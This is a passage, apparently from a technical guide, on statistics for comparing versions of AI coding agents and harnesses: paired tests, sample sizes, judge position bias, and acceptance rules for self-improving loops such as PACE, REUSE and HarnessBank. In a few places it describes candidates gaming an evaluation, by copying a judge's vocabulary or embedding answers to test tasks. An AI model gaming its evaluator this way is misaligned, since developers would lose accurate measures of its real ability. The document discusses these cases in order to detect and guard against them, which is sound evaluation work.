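The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of (A − a)(B − b). It is positive when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Dividing the variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gain.

If the developer tests the two versions on separate random samples, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. The candidate might then score higher only because its sample contained easier bugs. When both versions attempt the same bugs, an easy bug raises both scores, and the effect cancels when the scores are subtracted. Bugs that are hard with one harness are usually hard with another harness for the same assistant, so the covariance is large.

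In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) described this analysis for language models and recommended it whenever two models answer the same questions. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger population, so the standard error estimates how much the result might differ on another sample. A developer who cares only about the tasks in the test can ignore that uncertainty, but not the variation between runs.

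### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose the coding assistant attempts 200 bug reports under the candidate harness and under the baseline, with these results:

| | Baseline solves | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate solves | 108 | 24 |
| Candidate fails | 12 | 56 |

The candidate solves 132 tasks (66%) and the baseline 120 (60%), a gain of 6 points. The variances of the two scores are 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Both versions solve 54% of the tasks, so the covariance is 0.54 − 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.144.

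An unpaired analysis ignores the covariance and gives a standard error of √(0.4644/200), or 4.8 points, so the gain is only 1.25 standard errors above zero. The paired variance is 0.4644 − 0.288 = 0.1764, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so the gain is about 2.0 standard errors above zero. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 11.8 points. Matching this precision with separate samples would take about 527 tasks for each version.

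Only 36 tasks distinguish the two versions: the 24 that only the candidate solves and the 12 that only the baseline solves. Statisticians call these discordant pairs. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses nothing else. If neither version is better, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The usual form of the test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

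z = (24 − 12)/√(24 + 12) = 2.0.

This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.046, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The exact form of the test doubles the probability of 12 or fewer heads in 36 tosses, which gives about 0.065.

The exact test and the normal approximation disagree because the counts can change only by whole numbers. With 36 discordant pairs, a split of 24 to 12 has an exact p-value of 0.065, and the next possible split, 25 to 11, has one of 0.029. A developer who requires an exact p-value below 0.05 therefore needs a split of at least 25 to 11, which would occur in only 2.9% of cases if the versions were equally good. The normal approximation uses a smooth curve instead of these steps, which in effect counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p version of the exact test explicitly counts half and gives a p-value of 0.047 for the 24 to 12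 split.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0%. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never went above 5.4%, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. They recommend against the exact test because it misses too many real differences.

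Large samples can produce the same disagreement. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a leaderboard gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, with p-values of 0.049 from the normal approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. The developer should choose the test before seeing the results. In the earlier example, the p-values of 0.047 and 0.065 come from the same 36 tasks, and neither is strong evidence.

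A developer comparing several versions at once might instead use a regression, which needs a term for each task to keep the benefit of pairing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models this way. With a term for each question, the regression gave a standard error of 1.30 points, against 1.28 from direct paired tests. Without those terms, the standard error was close to the unpaired value.

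### How many tasks a comparison needs

For pass-or-fail tasks, the variance of the difference equals q − δ², where q is the share of discordant tasks and δ is the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the two-sided 5% level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²)/δ²

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With 18% discordant tasks, as in the example, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,560 tasks. Detecting 6 points takes about 385, so the example's 200 tasks were too few. If the true gain is 6 points, a test of that size would find it only about half the time.

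The next table assumes the same share of discordant tasks throughout.

| Tasks | Discordant tasks | Smallest gain with an exact p-value below 0.05 | Gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 14 points | 15.6 points |
| 100 | 18 | 10 points | 11.4 points |
| 200 | 36 | 7 points | 8.2 points |
| 500 | 90 | 4 points | 5.3 points |

Many agent benchmarks have 50 to 100 tasks, while successive harnesses often differ by a point or two. A single run on such a benchmark can confirm a large jump but gives almost no information about an ordinary edit. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the versions are equally good, and a significant result is likely to overestimate the difference between them. On 50 tasks, for example, a harness with a true gain of 3 points can reach significance only when luck raises its measured gain to at least 14 points.

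The share of discordant tasks, those that only one of the two systems gets right, matters as much as the number of tasks. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods for answering questions about long videos. Two ways of choosing frames disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable gain was 8.3 points. Other changes affected only 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers, which lowered the smallest detectable gain to between 3.1 and 5.4 points. On 200 questions, a 3-point gain from six wins and no losses has an exact p-value of 0.03, but the same gain from 21 wins and 15 losses could easily be chance.

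Before the first comparison, the developer does not know how many tasks will be discordant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that with one attempt per question, the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 60%, the variance would be about 0.24, and detecting a 3-point gain would take about 2,100 tasks. Comparing two similar harnesses may take fewer, as in the example, where the variance was 0.176.

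In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. But the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. The assumed correlation of 0.5 between the scores halves that variance from 1/6 to 1/12, which gives about 730 questions. The example also assumes that a model's score on a question never varies between attempts, so evaluating a coding agent usually takes more questions.

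Online calculators can introduce a larger error. Kotawala considered success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, which require 1,028 tasks. Three of five common formulas and tools included the variance of only one version's score, so Kotawala got only 515 after multiplying their unpaired sample sizes by one minus the correlation. A developer can avoid this error by using the variance of the task-by-task differences directly.

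Kotawala also checked 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. Every comparison with a gap above 5 points had enough questions.

The formula assumes that the developer fixes the number of tasks in advance. Checking after every task and stopping at the first significant result would produce many more false positives, unless the developer used a sequential test such as the one in ZayxShawn's *PACE* (2026).

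### Running each task several times

An agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. If two identical harnesses each have a 50% chance of solving a task, half the time one will solve it and the other will fail, making the task discordant. Some of the 36 discordant tasks in the example could have arisen this way. Running the baseline twice on the same tasks and comparing the results shows how many to expect from chance.

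Repeated runs reduce this noise. The developer runs each version K times on each task, averages the K scores, and subtracts the baseline's average from the candidate's. If the candidate solves a task in three of four runs and the baseline solves it in one, the difference for that task is 0.5. The developer then estimates the standard error from the spread of the 200 differences. McNemar's test doesn't apply to fractional scores, but the developer can use a paired t-test or a paired bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws 200 tasks with replacement, keeping both versions' scores for each task together.

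Suppose that 0.12 of the variance of 0.176 comes from variation between runs, and the remaining 0.056 from the candidate helping more on some tasks than others. Running each version four times on every task reduces the first part to 0.03 and leaves the second unchanged, so the standard error falls from 3.0 points to 2.1. More runs could not bring it below 1.7 points. Treating the 800 pairs of runs as 800 separate tasks would give 1.5 points, which is too low because that calculation also divides the 0.056 by four, although repeated runs do not reduce it.

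New tasks are a better use of the budget than repeated runs if they are available and cost no more. In this example, running each task four times reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a 3-point gain from 1,560 to about 780, but doubles the total number of runs. Repetition makes sense when the developer has run out of new tasks, as often happens.

Averaging helps most when most of the noise comes from the attempts. Wang compared two training methods that started from the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each training run raised it to 3.5. Wang estimates that the noise from the choice of tasks here was about a sixth of the noise from the attempts. All of Wang's evidence comes from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for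 scores from a judge model.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always picks the most likely word, as a way to remove the randomness with less compute, unless the system will run at that temperature. The change alters the behaviour under test and can shift the noise to the choice of questions. A model that was right 70% of the time on one question and 30% on another may now always pass the first and always fail the second. When Wang measured this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, more of the noise came from the choice of questions at the lower temperature, and the total hardly changed.

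### Tasks that come in groups

The standard errors so far assume that each task provides independent evidence. But the 200 bug reports might come from 25 repositories, with about eight in each. If the candidate adds a tool that works well with one repository's test suite, it may fix several bugs there and none elsewhere, and those fixes would be closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

For groups of equal size m, the variance of the gain increases by a factor of

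1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between the differences A − B for tasks in the same group. With eight bugs per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The standard error in the example grows from 3.0 points to 3.9, and the 6-point gain is only 1.55 standard errors above zero. In practice, the developer can use Miller's formula for clustered standard errors or a bootstrap that draws whole repositories instead of single bugs. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one.

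Kotawala applied the correction to differences between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as groups. For one pair, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to about 13,600, because the better model's lead came mainly from a few subjects. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from many possible subjects, so it is too severe if only those 14 matter. Likewise, a developer whose assistant will work only in the same 25 repositories has less reason to group by repository than one who wants to claim a gain on unfamiliar projects.

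### Giving both versions the same conditions

The developer should rerun the baseline alongside the candidate instead of reusing its old score, because the machines may have changed even if the evaluator's code has not. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, but that explained only part of the gain, because more memory also let the agent install large packages and run heavier test suites. On SWE-bench, raising memory to five times the baseline amount added only 1.5 points.

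Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure the effect. Running the two versions one after the other on each task, in random order, spreads such disturbances over both.

An incumbent's old score may also be too high, because the loop selected the incumbent for that score. A better candidate can then look worse than the incumbent. Rerunning the incumbent removes the effect of luck in the earlier run, but not any advantage the incumbent has on these particular tasks.

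Both versions need the same rule for handling crashes and timeouts. Suppose 12 of 200 runs crash under each version and the developer retries only the candidate's. If half the retries succeed, the candidate gains six tasks, or 3 percentage points, only because the baseline's crashed runs were not retried. This can easily happen when the developer is debugging the candidate but not the baseline.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue et al., 2026) repairs and retries runs that fail because a sandbox crashes or a test program times out, instead of counting them as the agent's failures. That is reasonable if the fault is unrelated to the harness. But a candidate that exhausts the memory by installing a huge package has caused its own crash, and retrying until it succeeds would hide a real weakness. The rule should list the faults that qualify for a retry, and whoever applies it should not know which version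 produced the run. If the developer drops a task because one version never completed it, they must drop it from both versions' results. Reporting the number of crashes for each version lets readers check whether the exclusions favoured one of them.

### Asking a judge which output is better

When a task has no pass or fail, a judge model can pick the better of two outputs, but it may favour whichever answer comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time. The deviation from one half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated by 12.5 points, so with that judge a candidate and baseline that were equally good would each win about 62% of comparisons in one position and 38% in the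 other. It also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question in the same order would not reveal the bias.

The judge should compare every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, so that a bias towards one position doesn't decide the result. A version wins a task only if the judge prefers it both times, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. Suppose the judge prefers the candidate in both orders on 70 tasks, prefers the baseline in both on 50, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 80. If the candidate always came first, it would win 150 of 200 comparisons. With both orders, the candidate wins 70 to 50 with 80 ties, and McNemar's formula gives z = 20/√120, or about 1.8.

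Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements. Randomising the order for each task avoids the extra judgements and removes position bias on average, but order-dependent verdicts then add noise. The judge's prompt also should not identify the new version. The reference prompt in *EPC* always shows the baseline second and prints the name of each strategy, so a preference for the first answer or for a name would look like a preference for the new strategy. The protocol sensibly records unreadable verdicts as ties and requires the results to include the tie rate.

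The effect of swapping the order of two responses depends on the judge and the material. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which uses responses containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the rate for the most consistent judge was 24%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate for three small models ranged from 25% to 76%. Some of these changes may be random rather than the result of a steady preference for one position. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges.

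Newer models may well be better, but a good result on one kind of text does not guarantee one on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by only 4.1 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on summaries, 908 of the model's verdicts depended on the order, and in 794 of those it chose the second answer both times. Trying both orders on a few dozen of the developer's own pairs is an easy way to find out whether a judge has a strong bias.

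### Errors that pairing leaves in place

Pairing reduces selection bias but does not remove it. Suppose the developer compares twenty candidates with the same baseline on the 200 tasks, and all are exactly as good as the baseline. With a paired standard error of 3.0 points and equally noisy scores for every version, the best candidate will still appear ahead by about 4 points on average.

If the optimiser has seen the tasks, pairing can make a false improvement look more convincing. For example, a candidate harness might be identical to the baseline except that it contains the answers to ten tasks the baseline fails. It could then win ten discordant pairs and lose none, which would give an exact p-value of 0.002.

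A flaw in the evaluator has the same effect when only the candidate exploits it. Wahi's prompt adopted the judge's vocabulary, so more tasks and repeated runs would only have narrowed the confidence interval around a gain in the wrong quantity.

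## Deciding whether to keep a proposed change

After each comparison, an acceptance rule determines whether the change is kept. The rule can accept a change that doesn't help (a false acceptance) or reject one that does (a false rejection). With a fixed number of tasks, making one error rarer makes the other more common.

### Keeping any change that raises the score

Greedy acceptance almost never rejects a good change, but it accepts many useless ones. Suppose the coding assistant has 40 validation tasks and every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. If the two versions disagree on 18% of tasks, or about seven, chance alone puts the candidate ahead about 42% of the time. A loop that reruns the incumbent in every round would therefore accept about 42 of 100 useless edits.

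Storing the incumbent's score instead of rerunning the incumbent reduces the number of lucky acceptances, because each one raises the score that the next candidate has to beat. Of 100 equally good candidates, on average at most about four would set a new record. But the stored score is then too high, so the loop also rejects some real improvements.

Useless edits make the harness longer and harder to understand, and some accepted edits do harm. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) examined GEPA, which by default keeps an edit if it raises the score on three games. At a success rate of 88%, an edit with no effect passes this test about 23% of the time, and an edit that deletes a part of the harness worth 4.6 points passes about 20% of the time. In the actual runs, accepted edits deleted useful parts 29 times, compared with about 30 expected without filtering. With ten games per decision,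 these deletions fell to 14% of the number expected without filtering.

A developer can also choose which version to ship because of a lucky score on a small set of tasks. Luo and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on a programming benchmark, where it selected the best of 15 generations based on one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The selected version scored 73.3% at selection and 53.3% when they evaluated it again.

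### PACE: a bet on every discordant pair

PACE, ZayxShawn's acceptance rule, treats each comparison as a betting game:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the next task. If both pass or both fail, leave the stake alone.
3. If only the candidate passes, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent passes, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20.
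5. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

Eight straight wins are enough because they bring the stake to about 25.6 (1.5⁸), while seven bring it to only 17.1. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, because nine wins and a loss leave the stake at 19.2.

With a threshold of 20, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. For such a candidate, wins are no more likely than losses, and the average of the two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.5, is 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Suppose the stake reached 20 in more than 5% of such games. A gambler who always stopped at that point would hold more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible because the stake starts at 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds no matter when the gambler stops. The developer can therefore check the stake after every task, which would invalidate an ordinary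 McNemar's test.

PACE also rejects many candidates that are better. If a candidate wins a share p of the discordant pairs, the logarithm of its stake changes by an average of

p ln 1.5 + (1 − p) ln 0.5

per pair. This is positive only when p exceeds ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%. A candidate that wins 60% of discordant pairs is a real improvement, but its stake tends to shrink, so it can pass only through an early lucky streak. The candidate in the earlier example, with 24 wins and 12 losses, would finish with a stake of about 4.

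Small task sets make this worse. A change that fixes five of 40 tasks and breaks none raises the score by 12.5 points, but its stake is only 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which is too small to pass if the developer uses each task once. A candidate needs a lead of at least eight tasks, or 20 points. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would accept the change with five wins, because a useless change would win five out of five with a probability of only 1 in 32.

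A different bet would move the threshold. Betting nine-tenths of the stake each time would accept a candidate after five straight wins, but one loss would cut the stake to a tenth. The stake would tend to grow only for candidates that win more than 78% of discordant pairs. With a bet of one-fifth, that share falls to 55%, but acceptance takes 17 wins even without a loss. Small bets therefore suit large task sets and modest gains.

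### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solving school arithmetic problems. In each round, another language model proposed one change to the system prompt. The acceptance rule used 40 development problems, and 120 separate audit problems measured whether each accepted change had helped.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would produce a large, known gain. The results are averages over five seeds.

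| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that did not help | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE found the real improvement every time and accepted nothing else. Its 20-point advantage over greedy acceptance on the larger model is uncertain, because the results of greedy acceptance had a standard deviation of 30 points between seeds. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE on both models, so the experiment supports requiring clear evidence but not betting in particular. The advantage of betting was that it could stop early, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model PACE used 1,712 problem evaluations, compared with 2,080 for greedy acceptance.

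A gain of 57 points is easy to detect. ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points. PACE recovered 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance recovered the full 18, but 17% of the changes it kept were harmful.

In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied from run to run. Over three seeds per model, greedy acceptance kept between 13 and 21 edits per run, and the audit found that 72% to 100% of them had no benefit. PACE accepted fewer than one edit every three runs. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the 3-billion-parameter model lost nothing, even though none of its accepted edits had helped in the audit. The audit ran the models at temperature zero instead of their usual 0.7, so a few of the edits that showed no benefit may have helped at 0.7.

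Results were similar on a second arithmetic benchmark and on science questions. All of these experiments involved editing the prompts of small models from one family. Nobody has yet shown that PACE works for an agent that rewrites its own tools and code, where each change may have a small effect and each task may take an hour.

### Covering the whole run with REUSE

PACE limits the error rate of each decision separately, so a run with 100 useless candidates could accept five of them on average and still be within its guarantee. The guarantee fails if the optimiser has adapted the candidate to the tasks, because a useless candidate can then win more than half of the discordant pairs. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits. A variant that corrected for repeated testing across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the planted improvement.

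REUSE, the rule by Sun and colleagues, instead limits the chance of any false acceptance in a run to 5%, however many rounds the run lasts. The optimiser receives only the decision to accept or reject each candidate, and the rule reserves part of the 5% for every possible history of these decisions.

Suppose the optimiser submits one candidate per round. In round t, after p earlier acceptances, the candidate's share of the error is

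0.05 × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ C(t − 1, p),

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the shares for all rounds and all histories never total more than 5%. If the hidden tasks also decide between several candidates in each round, the shares are smaller still.

REUSE allocates half of each share to a paired test and the other half to a lower limit on the size of the gain. In round one, the test requires a p-value below 0.6%, which eight wins without a loss would satisfy. In round four, after one acceptance that could have come in any of the three earlier rounds, the test requires a p-value below 0.007%, so the candidate needs 14 wins without a loss.

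Sun and colleagues tried the rule on a task that supplies plenty of data, predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. For 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a machine-learning program. The acceptance rules used 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and another 50,000 examples showed which accepted changes were real improvements. These are the totals and averages for 30 runs with the smaller evaluation set:

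| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of up to eight candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| McNemar's test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| The 5% divided equally among 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

Sun and colleagues call the rule in the second row "PACE-style", but it tests a fixed sample and involves no betting. The rule that divides the error equally was so strict that it accepted no changes in ten of the 30 runs, and its final gain was about a third of REUSE's.

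Greedy acceptance reached the same final gain as REUSE with both evaluation set sizes. Its false acceptances did little lasting damage here, since the worst one lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But every change REUSE accepted was a real improvement, which matters if each one goes straight into use.

REUSE also benefited from screening on development data. Its optimiser worked on a draft, checked it against 20,000 development examples, and submitted it to the hidden set only when its lead on those examples was at least 1.645 standard errors. In a later set of ten runs, this produced only about four submissions per run. When Sun and colleagues submitted a candidate in every round instead, REUSE accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 hidden examples and 3.3 with 10,000. Because every round used up some of the permitted error, the rule became too strict to accept most improvements. A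 developer with 50 validation tasks and no large development set should expect even fewer acceptances.

The guaranteed gain is also conservative. In the ten later runs, REUSE certified an average improvement of at least 0.7 points, while the measured improvement was 6.4 points.

### HarnessBank's four gates

A candidate can also score higher without its new code ever running. HarnessBank, the system by Luo and colleagues, checks for this before admitting a harness to its archive. A candidate has to pass four gates on a random sample of the training tasks:

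- Validity: the test produced complete results, after any retries for faulty infrastructure.
- Activation: the new mechanism ran at least once. Each change includes a signal that the program sends when the new code executes.
- Significance: the candidate's average lead over its parent is at least 1.96 standard errors, with three attempts per task.
- Gain: the candidate's score is higher than its parent's.

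The activation gate is useful and takes little work to apply. If an edit adds a way to recover from crashed tools and no tool crashes during the test, any difference in score must come from something else. The gain gate is redundant, because a candidate that leads by 1.96 standard errors is already ahead.

The value 1.96 is the usual threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Only positive differences can pass here, so the gate admits about 2.5 of every 100 useless candidates. The gate does not protect against overfitting, because the optimiser has already read the failures on these training tasks. Candidates that pass then run on all the training tasks and compete on score for a place in the archive.

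Luo and colleagues relied on a sealed test, a protected holdout, for evidence of real improvement. The task model was Qwen3.6-27B, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the changes.

| Benchmark | Gain on training tasks | Gain on sealed test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.3 points | 9.3 points |
| LiveCode | 21.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Omni-MATH | 12.7 points | 11.7 points |
| BrowseComp+ | 16.1 points | 13.9 points |
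| GDPval | 8.4 points | 9.2 points |
| AppWorld | 17.8 points | 15.4 points |
| SWE-bench | 13.9 points | 5.1 points |

All the test gains except the one on SWE-bench were statistically significant, which is a strong result for changes that left the model's weights alone. Luo and colleagues attribute the weak SWE-bench result to its small test set rather than to overfitting, but 26 tasks are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

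The significance gate itself contributed less than these results suggest. When Luo and colleagues removed it on Terminal-Bench 2, the search produced the same final harness, which scored 45.4% on the test. The gate did save computing time in this experiment. Without it, two harnesses with no demonstrable benefit entered the archive, and later rounds built on them. Apparent progress also continued, so the search ran to its limit of 20 rounds, whereas the search with the gate stopped after ten.

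### Comparing the error rates

The paired example with 200 tasks and 36 discordant pairs shows how the rules reduce one error at the expense of increasing the other. In the last column, the candidate is truly 6 points better and wins two-thirds of discordant pairs on average. The calculation assumes one attempt per task and an optimiser with no information about the tasks.

| Rule | Wins and losses required | Useless candidate passes | Better candidate passes |
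|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 19 to 17 | 43% | 97% |
| HarnessBank's significance gate | 24 to 12 | 3.3% | 58% |
| PACE | 8 to 0, 10 to 1, or a later equivalent | 3.4% | 46% |
| REUSE, round one | 26 to 10 | 0.6% | 30% |
| REUSE, round four after one acceptance | 30 to 6 | 0.003% | 2% |

The significance gate admits slightly more than 2.5% of useless candidates here because wins and losses come in whole numbers. PACE has almost the same rate of false acceptances but misses more real improvements because it allows the developer to stop at any time. If the developer is going to run all 200 tasks anyway, the fixed test is the better choice.

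REUSE would reject almost every ordinary improvement after a few rounds on a set this small. Its guarantee is attractive for a long, unattended run with thousands of test cases that need few resources to run, but most coding agents have too few tasks for it.

### Why a search may need weak candidates

The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens to the rejected version. If the loop deletes it, an idea may be lost for good. An archive can keep a weak version with one useful feature until a later edit combines that feature with others.

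In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of changes from an evolved harness separately on command-line tasks. With the seed harness, 69.9% of attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 69.1% with one group alone and 68.0% with the other, but rose to 72.6% with the complete evolved harness. A greedy rule applied to each group separately would have rejected both. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

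The best current version may also be a poor starting point for further changes. The same study took 16 evolved harnesses, in four groups of four, and generated three new candidates from each harness. The highest-scoring harness did not lead to the largest average improvement in any group. This is probably partly an artefact, because a lucky score for a harness makes its successors' gains look smaller. It is still a reason not to base the whole search on a single winner.

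The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who replayed admission decisions on versions saved from 16 earlier optimisation runs. Each run supplied a pool of four versions: the seed, the final choice, the last candidate and one from partway through. They applied each method's original admission rule and then a stricter one, which required a higher average score and limited the losses on individual tasks. They identified the best version in each pool by testing on separate tasks, with eight attempts per task.

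The original rules kept the best version in 15 of the 16 pools, and the strict rule kept it in only six. In three pools, the best version was the seed, which every rule kept automatically. In the other 13, where a changed version was best, the original rules kept it in 12 and the strict rule in three.

These counts make the lenient rules look better than they are. The original rules kept all four versions in 13 pools, which guarantees keeping the best one but doesn't help the developer find it. The "best" version may also have ranked first by luck, since the separate sets had only 20 or 27 tasks.

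The strict rule was also poorly suited to so little data. It used two attempts at each of 19 or 20 tasks and allowed losses totalling about one task, with no credit for gains on other tasks. If each attempt at eight of the 20 tasks had a 50% chance of success, a version identical to the incumbent would lose an average of 1.5 tasks by chance and usually be rejected. The replays are good evidence against regression limits that ignore noise, but they don't rule out strict tests with enough data.

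### Lenient during the search, strict at release

A developer can use different acceptance rules for the search and for release, because a false acceptance wastes computing time during the search but gives users a useless or harmful change at release.

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) applies this distinction to an agent that revises its own written advice. A new version becomes the working version if its validation score is at least as high as the current one's, so the search can move between versions with equal scores. The version for release changes only when a candidate beats the best validation score so far. If no candidate does, the agent runs without any added advice, as happened on a simulated shopping benchmark where every revision lowered the validation score.

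Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search without separate validation tasks. On a set of text-based household tasks, an agent using the resulting advice scored 100% on the tasks used to select it and 66.7% on the test. The test score was 67.3% with separate validation tasks and 63.6% with no advice. Validation therefore made little difference to the agent's performance here, but without it the selection score did not show how well the agent would do on the test.

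Their release rule is strict only in rejecting ties. It still greedily accepts any candidate that beats the best score so far. If ten candidates perform no differently from the original agent, all the scores are independent and ties are rare, the chance that at least one candidate outscores the original is ten in eleven. A release decision should require a lead that would rarely arise by chance, on tasks whose contents the optimiser cannot see.

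Even a simple final selection on more data can correct some of the errors from a lenient search. In the experiments with GEPA, 31 of 150 candidates had lost a useful table during the search. The final selection, on 40 validation games, favoured candidates that still had the table. None of the 26 accepted edits to the relevant file in the chosen harnesses' histories had removed it.

For the search, a sensible default is to keep any candidate that runs correctly, activates its new code and is not clearly worse than its parent. Limiting the archive to a few versions for each type of failure stops it from filling with near-copies. A loop without an archive needs a stricter rule, because every later version inherits whatever the loop accepts. PACE is useful in such a loop if each run is expensive and the developer expects large gains.

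Before testing candidates for release, the developer should decide how many to submit. With five submissions and only yes-or-no answers, the optimiser could write at most 31 different candidates across all possible sequences of answers. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among them leaves 0.16% for each. If 36 of 200 tasks were discordant, a candidate would then need at least 28 wins and at most 8 losses, a lead of at least 10 percentage points.

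Few single edits produce a lead that large. The developer can submit several promising edits as one version, as REUSE's optimiser did with its drafts. The combined gain is easier to detect, although a harmful edit may pass along with the useful ones. If the combined version fails, the developer can keep it in the archive as a starting point.

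## Recognising overfitting to the evaluation

A candidate that passes an acceptance rule has beaten its baseline on one set of tasks, in one set of runs and under one evaluator. The gain may shrink when any of these changes. A developer can change them one at a time to estimate how much of the gain depends on each.

### Four tests of one gain

Suppose the coding assistant's seed solves 60% of the search tasks and the winning candidate scored 72% during the search. The developer then does the following:

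1. Rerun both versions on the same tasks. The candidate scores 68%, so 4 of the 12 points were luck in the runs that got it selected.
2. Run both versions on new tasks with the same evaluator. The candidate scores 64%, so another 4 points depended on the search tasks.
3. Score the outputs from step 2 with an independent evaluator. The candidate scores 62%, so 2 points came from exploiting the original evaluator.
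4. Run both versions on a different benchmark, to see whether the remaining 2 points extend to other kinds of work.

This example keeps the seed's score at 60% in the first three steps to simplify the arithmetic. In practice its score would change too, so the developer should compare gains. If the new tasks were harder and the two versions scored 55% and 59%, the gain would still be 4 points. The gain in the fourth step can't be subtracted from the earlier ones because it comes from another benchmark, which has a different scale.

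A rerun removes only the luck of particular attempts. An assistant that always produced the same output for each task would score 72% again, and the drop in step 2 would combine all the selection noise with adaptation to the tasks. Even when an assistant's output varies between runs, some of the 4 points lost in step 2 may come from choosing a candidate that happened to suit these tasks.

The baseline needs a rerun as well, especially if its failures determined which tasks went into the test. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small language model trained on problems it sets itself. The first round of training appeared to help, but the effect disappeared on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs chosen without regard to the original model's answers. Accuracy fell by 37 points on the 194 programs the original model had answered correctly and rose by 4 points on the rest, so the total barely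 changed. Later rounds did produce gains on the fresh exam.

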